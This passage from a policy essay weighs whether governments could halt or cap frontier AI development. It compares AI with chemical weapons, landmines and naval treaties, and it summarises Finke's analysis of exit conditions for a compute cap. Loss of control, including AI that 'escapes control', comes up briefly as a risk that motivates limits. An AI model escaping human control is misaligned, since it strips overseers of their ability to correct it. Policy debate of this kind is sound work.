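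Supporters of a halt can reply that chemicals and nuclear materials are also general-purpose, and that governments learned to limit certain uses and quantities. They can add that companies could do more with the models they have. In one example by Dean and Larsen, a company cuts capabilities research from 66 to 20 percent of its computing and uses 51 percent to serve customers. IFP, an American think tank, also proposes moving computing and staff to new applications if automated research passes a dangerous threshold. This reply is persuasive about the benefits of existing models, but less so about cures that only a more capable model could find.

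The second difference is that private companies build frontier AI. A government can order its army to destroy its landmines, but AI companies have customers and shareholders and can lobby against a law. Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks when Amodei published the November essay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A government can, however, regulate companies without first persuading a foreign rival, which makes safety cases easier to introduce.

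Frontier AI, unlike submarines, is mostly in private hands. That does not rule out a treaty, since the Chemical Weapons Convention already reaches private companies through their governments. The difference also may not last. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes a growing national interest in having the most capable systems, and Scher and colleagues expect that governments may build secret facilities once they understand what is at stake. If armed forces come to depend on frontier models, their governments will defend the models as they defended submarines. That would be a reason to agree on limits while the technology is still mostly privately owned.

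A developer who fears losing control of AI also has a reason to hold back even if its rivals do not, because it may be among the victims of a model it cannot control. By contrast, an army that gave up gas would have been at a disadvantage unless its enemies did too. Landmines are a partial parallel to AI, since giving them up can protect a country's own civilians.

There is some evidence that this fear affects what companies do. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights and improve alignment. Lotz reports that no security incident forced the delay and that Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had taken a similar step.

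But fear of losing control can also push a developer to race. A company that thinks AI is dangerous but trusts itself more than its rivals may conclude that building it first is safest. Fear also restrains only the developers who feel it, so the least worried developer may set the pace. A six-week delay shows that companies will give up some time without a guarantee from their rivals, but it is weak evidence that they would give up several years.

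### How an agreement should end

Finke's paper, which appeared in July 2026, examines how governments might relax or end a compute cap. It looks at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and finds that none sets out the conditions under which it would end because it had achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mainly deal with countries that want to leave early. A good condition for relaxing the cap, Finke argues, would reflect the real level of danger, be easy to verify, respect national sovereignty and have a successful precedent. No option does well on all four:

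| Option | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Developers can prepare to speed up when it expires |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Experts may disagree about what is enough |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Safe use of weaker models proves little about stronger ones |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | A country whose participation is essential can hold up the end |
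| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | Parties may dispute whether the reason is valid |

Finke recommends combining several of these. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Extraordinary events would allow a country to withdraw with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and members should be able to respond if an outsider began building one.

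This plan fixes a fault in the calls for a halt to gene editing by having a named body write the conditions. But it also gives a government that wants to resume an easy way to do so. If every party must agree to an extension, any one of them can refuse and let the limits lapse. Finke suggests that governments could instead let a smaller group of signatories approve the next phase.

If the default is instead that the cap stays until governments agree to lift it, the limits could outlast the danger. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, sees little risk of an extremely long halt, because people are unlikely to forget a technology with such large benefits. The American restriction on embryo editing suggests that a halt can at least continue for years without a review of its reasons. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, worries instead that a country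 might stop and later resume in a worse position. A fixed five-year halt carries that risk if researchers have not solved the main safety problems by the time it ends. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the danger substantially but might still be too short.

The withdrawal clause may matter more than the end date. Five countries left the mine ban with six months' notice once they feared Russia enough, and Finke's notice period for AI is shorter. Finke would omit the clause if no country outside the agreement could realistically build frontier AI, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. But that treaty let any party end it with two years' notice, and Japan did so in 1934. Under Finke's clause, the remaining governments would have four months to decide whether to keep the cap without the departing country.
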